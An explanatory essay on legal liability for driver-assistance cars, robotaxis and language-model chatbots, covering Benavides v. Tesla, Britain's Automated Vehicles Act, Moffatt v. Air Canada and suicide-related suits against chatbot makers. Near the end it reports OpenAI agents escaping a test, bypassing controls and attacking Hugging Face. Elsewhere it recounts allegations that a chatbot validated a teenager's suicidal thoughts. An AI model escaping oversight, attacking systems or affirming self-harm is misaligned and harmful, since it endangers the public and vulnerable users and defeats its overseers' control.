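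Part of the appeal is about how to apply Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is three times the compensatory damages. Bloom compared the $200 million in punitive damages with the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which puts the award well under the cap. The three states and Tesla argue that the cap should be based only on Tesla's share of the $129 million. The cap would then be about $128 million, and Tesla would owe about $170 million in all. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of its share, which would bring the total down to about $85 million.

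The two sides also fought over the car's crash data. In its motion, Tesla said Bloom had found no bad faith in its handling of evidence. Electrek reports that two months later she sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Without that researcher, the jury would have known much less about what the car had detected.

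### A computer driver's duty of care

*Benavides* took more than four years from the first complaint to the verdict. Few people with a broken wrist could afford to prove a design defect this way. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who commented on the San Francisco power cut, and the law professor William Widen therefore propose a simpler claim for cars that drive themselves. Their *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* asks legislators to create a legal fiction, the "computer driver", which would be negligent whenever it failed to match the care expected of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would pay for the computer driver's negligence.

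Suppose a robotaxi runs a red light and hits a cyclist. To prove a design defect, her lawyers may need engineers to examine the software, identify the flaw and describe a better design. Under the computer-driver rule, they could instead show the jury a video of the car running the light. An attentive person would have stopped, so the computer driver was negligent, regardless of what went wrong in its code. Koopman introduces this rule in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), which keeps product liability for its more usual role but not as the only remedy for everyday crashes.

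A company could not defend itself by pointing to its fleet's low crash rate. Koopman and Widen list avoiding negligent driving as a requirement separate from being safer than human drivers overall. Courts similarly hold a driver liable for a crash she causes by running a red light, even if she has driven carefully for 30 years.

The rule has gaps. A car with sensors on every side can sometimes avoid a crash that no human could. If it fails to, it has still met the human standard of care, and the victim would have to go back to product liability. The comparison is also hard to apply in situations that people have no settled way of handling, such as when hundreds of cars lose contact with their control centre at once. The cyclist would also get nothing if an attentive human would have hit her too.

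*Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* describes how courts broadened the idea of fault in motor accidents until it lost much of its original meaning. Drivers make small mistakes all the time, yet courts treat a mistake that injures someone as negligence. If judges were as strict with software, the computer driver's duty would come close to liability without fault.

The proposal would have helped less in *Benavides*, where a human was supposed to be driving and the main complaint was that the car's design encouraged him to stop driving. But Koopman and Widen do set rules for dividing fault when a car hands control to a person. The time allowed for taking over matters a great deal. If fault passed to the driver as soon as the alert sounded, she would become a moral crumple zone, because nobody can take over instantly.

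### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, after years of work by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. In an early consultation paper, the two commissions reviewed human factors research before proposing a new role, the "user-in-charge".

Under the Act, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Ministers must set safety principles aimed at a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers, which is more demanding than matching the average driver.

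Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for keeping it up to that standard. The government can fine this company, order it to fix a problem, or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information from regulators, or giving them false safety information, is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously hurt as a result.

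The user-in-charge sits where she could take control but isn't driving. While the system is on, she can't be guilty of an offence that arises from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. She must still be fit to drive and have insurance. If the car issues a proper request for her to take over, her immunity ends when the time allowed runs out, whether or not she has responded. When a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems. If a robotaxi firm's cars blocked junctions in a power cut, the firm would be answerable under that duty.

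The Act also makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way likely to make people think the car can drive itself. British prosecutors could bring a case over a commercial like Tesla's without waiting for a crash or proving that a particular driver saw it.

Most of this is not yet in force. The government plans to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services coming first. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

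### Germany and the United States

Germany has allowed level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021, on condition that a technical supervisor is available. The supervisor need not watch the vehicle continuously, but must be able to switch it off remotely and to approve a manoeuvre it proposes when it can't continue by itself. The job is similar to a Waymo remote worker's, but German law defines it and requires technical qualifications. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company running it, must compensate victims without proof of fault, up to a legal limit, and must also insure the supervisor. Victims can also sue the manufacturer for a defective product, and the revised EU Product Liability Directive widens the scope for such claims.

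The United States has no single scheme of liability. The federal government regulates vehicles as equipment, while the states license drivers and decide most questions of liability. Driving software is part of the vehicle but also does the driver's job, so it fits both categories. Widen and Koopman (2023) argue in *Winning the Imitation Game* that treating it as a driver would keep liability questions with the states.

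State rules on traffic offences differ. California police long had no way to ticket a car without a driver. Since July 2026 they have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice carries no fine, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles can use it when deciding whether to restrict the company's permit. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law. A 2025 law there also requires commercial driverless services to have state authorisation, which officials can suspend if the vehicles endanger the public.

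Federal action in 2026 has focused more on safety than on compensation. In February a House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require developers to prepare a safety case, an evidence-based argument that their vehicles are safe. According to Electrek, NHTSA moved its investigation of how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility to a more advanced stage covering 3.2 million cars. The investigation could lead to a recall, but a recall would not compensate people injured in crashes.

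### One crash under three sets of rules

Suppose the same crash happens in Florida, San Francisco and Britain. In each place, a car runs a red light at night and breaks a pedestrian's pelvis, and a court would value her losses at $900,000. The Florida car is a level 2 vehicle whose driver was reading a message. The San Francisco car is an empty robotaxi. The British car is an authorised vehicle whose user-in-charge was also reading, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is fully in force.

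| | Level 2 car, Florida | Robotaxi, San Francisco | Authorised vehicle, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The driver, and the manufacturer if a jury finds a defect | The robotaxi company or its insurer, once she proves negligence or a defect | The vehicle's insurer, which may recover from the company at fault |
| Who can be punished | The driver; the manufacturer through punitive damages | The company, mainly through its permits | The self-driving entity, but not the user for the way the car drove |
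| Who must explain | The driver to the police; the manufacturer mainly if someone sues | The company to state and federal regulators | The self-driving entity to regulators and official accident inspectors |

If a Florida jury divided the fault as the jury did in *Benavides*, the driver would owe $603,000 and the manufacturer $297,000. Each would owe only its own share, so if the driver had few assets and little insurance, the pedestrian might never receive most of the money. She would also have to pay for experts to get the $297,000 from the manufacturer. In San Francisco, she would have a strong case against a single solvent company, which would probably settle. In Britain, she would not have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless.

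Punishment follows a different pattern. The Florida driver is the easiest person to punish, as the safety driver was after the Tempe crash. In San Francisco, prosecutors would need to prove criminal fault by the company or someone in it. They have had more success prosecuting dishonesty. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false report about a robotaxi that had dragged a pedestrian. In Britain, the user would not be punished for reading, because the system allowed her to.

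All three companies may have to explain the crash to somebody, but none of these places requires anyone to explain it directly to the pedestrian. Kiener's strict moral answerability would require that even if nobody had been careless. She might learn the most in Florida, because a trial can make internal documents public, but only if the case goes to trial. Tesla settled another suit, over a crash into a fire truck, just before a jury could hear it, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026).

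### Whether heavy damages deter useful innovation

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) calls the *Benavides* verdict an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs claimed that the car needed geofencing (software limits on where a system will run) and a camera watching the driver because it had Autopilot, not that every car needed them. The Chamber infers that Tesla could have reduced its risk of liability by selling a car with no driver assistance. It adds that juries judge old designs with hindsight, and that brakes that react to objects outside the lane would also react to things that are not there and could cause rear-end collisions.

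The point about brakes is good, and Ford's engineers faced the same compromise. The argument is weaker for limits on where the system runs and better checks on driver attention. Federal investigators had recommended both after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that had an eye-tracking camera and worked only on mapped highways. A jury could think, without relying on hindsight, that Tesla could have done something similar by 2019.

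The Chamber also assumes that Autopilot saves lives. Automatic emergency braking prevents crashes, but the evidence that hands-free steering does so is poor. People would die if large verdicts led carmakers to drop emergency braking, but if carmakers responded by limiting Autopilot to motorways, the main loss might be convenience.

Without punitive damages, a manufacturer that shares fault with drivers may spend too little on safety. Suppose a better monitoring system would cost $100 million across a fleet and prevent $200 million of harm. The system is clearly worth fitting, but if juries put a third of the fault on the manufacturer, it saves the company only about $67 million in damages, so the company does better by leaving it out. Economists suggest setting total damages at the harm divided by the chance that the company has to pay for it. The $243 million award against Tesla is 1.9 times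 the $129 million of harm, which would be about right if companies paid in 53% of comparable cases. Nobody knows the real share, but many earlier suits against Tesla ended in dismissal or settlement, so the award is not obviously too large by this standard, although Florida law also requires proof of something close to recklessness for punitive damages.

Regulators' fines are unlikely to have the same effect. By the Chamber's own figures, the maximum federal penalty for a related series of violations is $105 million, or about $52 for each of the roughly two million cars in the Autopilot recall.

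Robotaxis are evidence against the idea that liability generally discourages companies from developing automated vehicles. Waymo has kept expanding although it can't pass the blame to a driver, and its liability gives it a reason to prevent crashes. But nobody can count the products that companies abandoned because they feared being sued, and a start-up could not survive a $243 million judgment as Tesla can.

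The strongest complaint about heavy damages is that companies can't predict them. In February 2025, the Florida District Court of Appeal refused to allow punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, a case about another fatal Autopilot crash, and called the features "state-of-the-art". Bloom allowed them four months later, partly because she had more evidence of what Tesla knew and what other carmakers had managed to do. An engineer choosing a lockout period can't learn much from one case with no punitive damages and another with $200 million. A cap would reduce the larger award, but the engineer still wouldn't know how long the lockout should be. She could learn that from a published minimum standard for driver monitoring.

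## Who is liable for what a language model says or does

Courts have decided far fewer cases about language models than about cars, and the basic questions are still open. Suppose a language model drafts a discharge letter that lists ten times the right dose, and the patient ends up in intensive care. She might sue the developer that trained the model, the hospital that deployed it or the doctor who signed the letter. More than one of them can be liable, but for different reasons. If she had asked a chatbot for the dose at home, there would be no hospital or doctor to sue, and the developer would argue that she should have checked the answer.

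### Businesses that deploy a chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, people who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline refused such claims after travel, as another page of the site stated. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights there and back and applied for the reduction within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot's answer contained "misleading words", but the airline offered only a $200 coupon.

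In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers thought this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", though the airline did not use those words. He answered that the chatbot is just part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for all the information there.

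Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. A customer who sues on this ground must show that the business owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave them false or misleading information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers awarded Moffatt the $650.88 difference between the fares, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

The decision has less legal weight than its fame suggests. It did not come from a court, as Business Law Today notes, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms that it never produced and giving no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have been an LLM, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, but Rivers's reasoning would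 apply to any software on a company's site. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the ruling as a small step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

In later cases about false statements by LLMs other than customer-service chatbots, courts have ruled both for and against the developer. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg treated a false claim by the chatbot Grok about a campaign group's funding as a statement by its developer, xAI, and temporarily barred the company from repeating it. But in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a judge in Georgia ruled for the developer after ChatGPT told a journalist that a radio host had embezzled money. The judge held that the journalist could not reasonably have taken this as fact, because he had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and soon found out that the story was false.

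A business may not escape liability just by putting a similar warning beside its chatbot. The journalist was testing a general tool, whereas Moffatt was asking a company about its own refund rules, and Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A warning that covered every answer would leave customers paying for the chatbot's errors while the business kept what it saved on staff.

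### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies to products but generally not to services. If ChatGPT is a product, an injured person can win by proving that a defect in its design caused the harm, even if OpenAI took reasonable care. If it is a service, she usually has to prove that OpenAI was careless.

Megan Garcia brought the first important case in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that she treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design, such as missing safeguards, but not for claims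 about the ideas it expressed. Google, where the app's founders had developed the underlying technology, also remained a defendant. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her view that Google had allegedly taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. A firm that supplies a model for another company's chatbot may therefore face the same claims as that company.

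The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Conway's ruling is one trial judge's view, made at a stage when judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so other courts need not follow it.

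California courts are now considering who is liable for what a language model says. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), written by lawyers who represent families, sets out the parents' allegation that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims of strict liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown risk factors for years before he used it, and that it did not cause his death.

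Both sides could be right about the facts. A death can have more than one cause, as the judge in *Benavides* said of that crash. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that he would not have died without ChatGPT, but they don't make the harm less foreseeable if he told the chatbot about them. Each side can also use the 100 referrals, either as evidence that the safeguard worked as designed or as evidence that the software detected a crisis 100 times and still continued the conversation.

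The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined *Raine* with eleven other suits in February 2026, over Matthew Raine's objection, and paused them until a judge was assigned to all twelve. The petition that led to the order lists the features that families call defective: a memory that stores intimate details, a human-like manner, a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels, and constant pressure to continue the conversation. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service. At the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families still did not know whether the company could be held legally responsible.

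OpenAI is right that ChatGPT behaves differently with each user and changes with each update, so a jury cannot examine it as it would a ladder. But the usual reasons for strict liability still apply, because the developer controls the design, millions of people receive the same design, and none of them can inspect it.

The families may not need to win this argument, because a negligence claim does not require a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that had harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. But proving negligence requires evidence of what the company knew and what it could reasonably have done, which is expensive to get.

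### Whether its output is protected speech

Developers also argue that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, bars many of these suits. Courthouse News reports that Character Technologies cited earlier cases in which plaintiffs blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons and Dragons. Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output.

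FIRE, a free-speech group, objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers shape an LLM through expressive decisions about its training, so its output carries their expression. AEI, a think tank, compared chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court has held to be protected speech. The comparison is fair for a chatbot that plays a character in a story.

FIRE's argument is stronger for some answers than for others. A developer that trains a model to present both sides of a political dispute has made an editorial choice. But a developer cannot easily argue both that an answer was its own expression and that nobody could have foreseen it. Users' right to receive information is a better basis for protection because it doesn't depend on what the developer meant. For example, an adult who asks about suicide in *Hamlet* has an interest in getting an answer.

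Even if chatbot output is speech, suits over it can succeed. People win cases over fraud, defamation and false commercial statements, all of which consist of words. A court could also find a company negligent for not checking users' ages, or for not interrupting a conversation after repeated signs of suicidal thinking, without judging any opinion the chatbot expressed. Claims are more difficult when the only proposed safeguard is that the model should have said something different. Training largely determines what an LLM says, so in those claims there is almost no difference between design and ideas, which Conway treated as distinct.

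### What a developer has to foresee

Other suits concern people who harmed others after talking to a chatbot. A woman whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman intended, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

That answer is harder to give when the company's own agents do the harm. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over two and a half days. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew that the models could act destructively, tested them without their usual safeguards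 and missed signs that they had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that the models had bypassed its controls and said it was strengthening those controls.

Perhaps nobody at OpenAI predicted an attack on Hugging Face, but it may be enough that the company knew of the general danger, as with Himmelreich's commander, who sends out a drone without knowing whom it will hit. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Any that happened before July would be strong evidence of what OpenAI knew, while later ones would mainly show that the problem had continued.

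### The doctor or lawyer who signs

A professional who signs an LLM's work generally has the same duty as if she had written it herself. Lawyers learned this from the cases about invented citations, and the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) tells them to understand a tool's limits and check its output as closely as the task requires. Doctors must treat patients as a reasonably competent doctor would, whatever software they use.

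There are good reasons to hold a doctor liable for a model's error in something she signs. She knows the patient, has the training to notice a tenfold overdose and offers her own judgement, not the model's. The patient did not choose the software and cannot assess it. If a signature no longer carried a duty, the doctor would have less reason to read what she signed.

Ignoring the software may not protect a doctor either. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if he followed the advice than if he rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not protect him in the same way. Participants judged short written stories, not trials, but their answers suggest that jurors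 will ask why a doctor overruled a tool that was right.

The duty is fair when the signer has the time, information and authority to carry it out. The doctor with 45 seconds for each drafted reply doesn't have enough time. An injured patient should still be able to recover full compensation from the clinic, which employs the doctor and set her schedule. A licensing board deciding whether to discipline her should consider what she could realistically have done, as Judge Robinson did with the five Kansas lawyers. A doctor who runs her own practice and sets her own pace can't use the schedule as an excuse.

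People who consult a chatbot for themselves have no professional duty, though courts can often reduce their damages if they were careless. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. The parents call this practising medicine without a licence. A general warning to consult a doctor should count for little if the same conversation contains detailed instructions for proceeding without a doctor.

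Some lawmakers prefer to keep certain tasks for people. Since August 2025, an Illinois law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, has barred companies from offering the public therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions. They must also review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 for each violation.

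The law makes it easy to tell who is responsible for a client's therapy, but it may miss the most dangerous conversations. Neither Sewell Setzer nor Adam Raine was using an app sold as therapy, and the ban may not cover a general chatbot that a teenager confides in. Yet it does cover a carefully tested therapy program for people who can't afford a therapist. And if a therapist approves AI-drafted plans without reading them, the client can sue the therapist but has little more protection from a bad plan.

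### Europe's new product rules

The EU has answered one of the questions that the California courts are considering. Its revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or online, so an LLM's developer can be strictly liable for a defect. The directive covers products put on the market from December 9, 2026, and exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

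The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, which could include the AI Act's Article 14 once it applies; or
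- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

| What happens | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A medical chatbot recommends a tenfold overdose, and the patient suffers kidney damage | Yes, if the court treats the advice as a defect in the software |
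| Conversations with a chatbot cause a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes, on the same condition |
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| An agent deletes a company's accounts | No, because the data were for professional use |
| An airline's chatbot gives the wrong refund rule | No, because the only loss is money |
| A model rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity | No, because discrimination alone does not count as damage |

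The condition in the first two rows could matter a lot. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a wrong dose from a chatbot is also only wrong information. The courts will have to decide, but the better view is that the chatbot's error is a failure in how the product works, because the chatbot produces the wrong dose itself, while the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake.

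Developers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. If the defence succeeds, the victim bears the loss, which is close to the situation Matthias described. The defence should seldom excuse invented facts or wrong doses, because developers have known about these errors for years.

The directive is aimed mainly at manufacturers, so it does little about a hospital that gives its doctors no time to check a model's output. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, including those against organisations that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a proven fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw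 the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

Without it, people still have remedies under national law, and the job applicant can use the EU's discrimination rules, which already ease the burden of proof. Someone who loses money because a bank carelessly relied on a faulty model is worse off. She has to prove under her country's ordinary rules that the bank was at fault and that this caused her loss, and she may have no way to find out what the software did.

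### Compensation without explanation

Whether anyone deserves blame can matter even if somebody always pays. Moffatt recovered the whole difference in fares without learning why the chatbot had given the wrong rule. Rivers did not order Air Canada to correct the chatbot, though the airline had already said it planned to. Suppose a chatbot misleads 100 travellers in this way and only one goes to a tribunal. The airline pays $812 and keeps about $64,000 that it would have refunded to the other 99 if it had honoured the chatbot's advice.

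The *Garcia* settlement had a similar result in a much more serious case. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that court documents did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell what the family received or whether the companies promised to change anything. The settlement also ended the prospect of a trial where engineers would have to explain their decisions under oath. Garcia's suit may still have made a difference. Character Technologies announced suicide-prevention resources the day she filed it and, in November 2025, while the case was pending, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

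Strict liability can even make it cheaper for a developer to withhold evidence than to disclose it. Under the new EU rules, if a developer withholds its test results, the court presumes that its product was defective. If the claim is worth €50,000 and the results would encourage a hundred similar claims, the developer may prefer to withhold them and lose the case. The victim is then paid in full, but other users still face the same defect.

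Damages therefore help most with the gap in active responsibility, one of the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to look for dangers. They help much less with accountability. In its suit, California goes further and asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, and the attorney general complains that the company has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Legislators could require developers to report serious incidents routinely and publish what they changed afterwards, even when they have settled with the victims.
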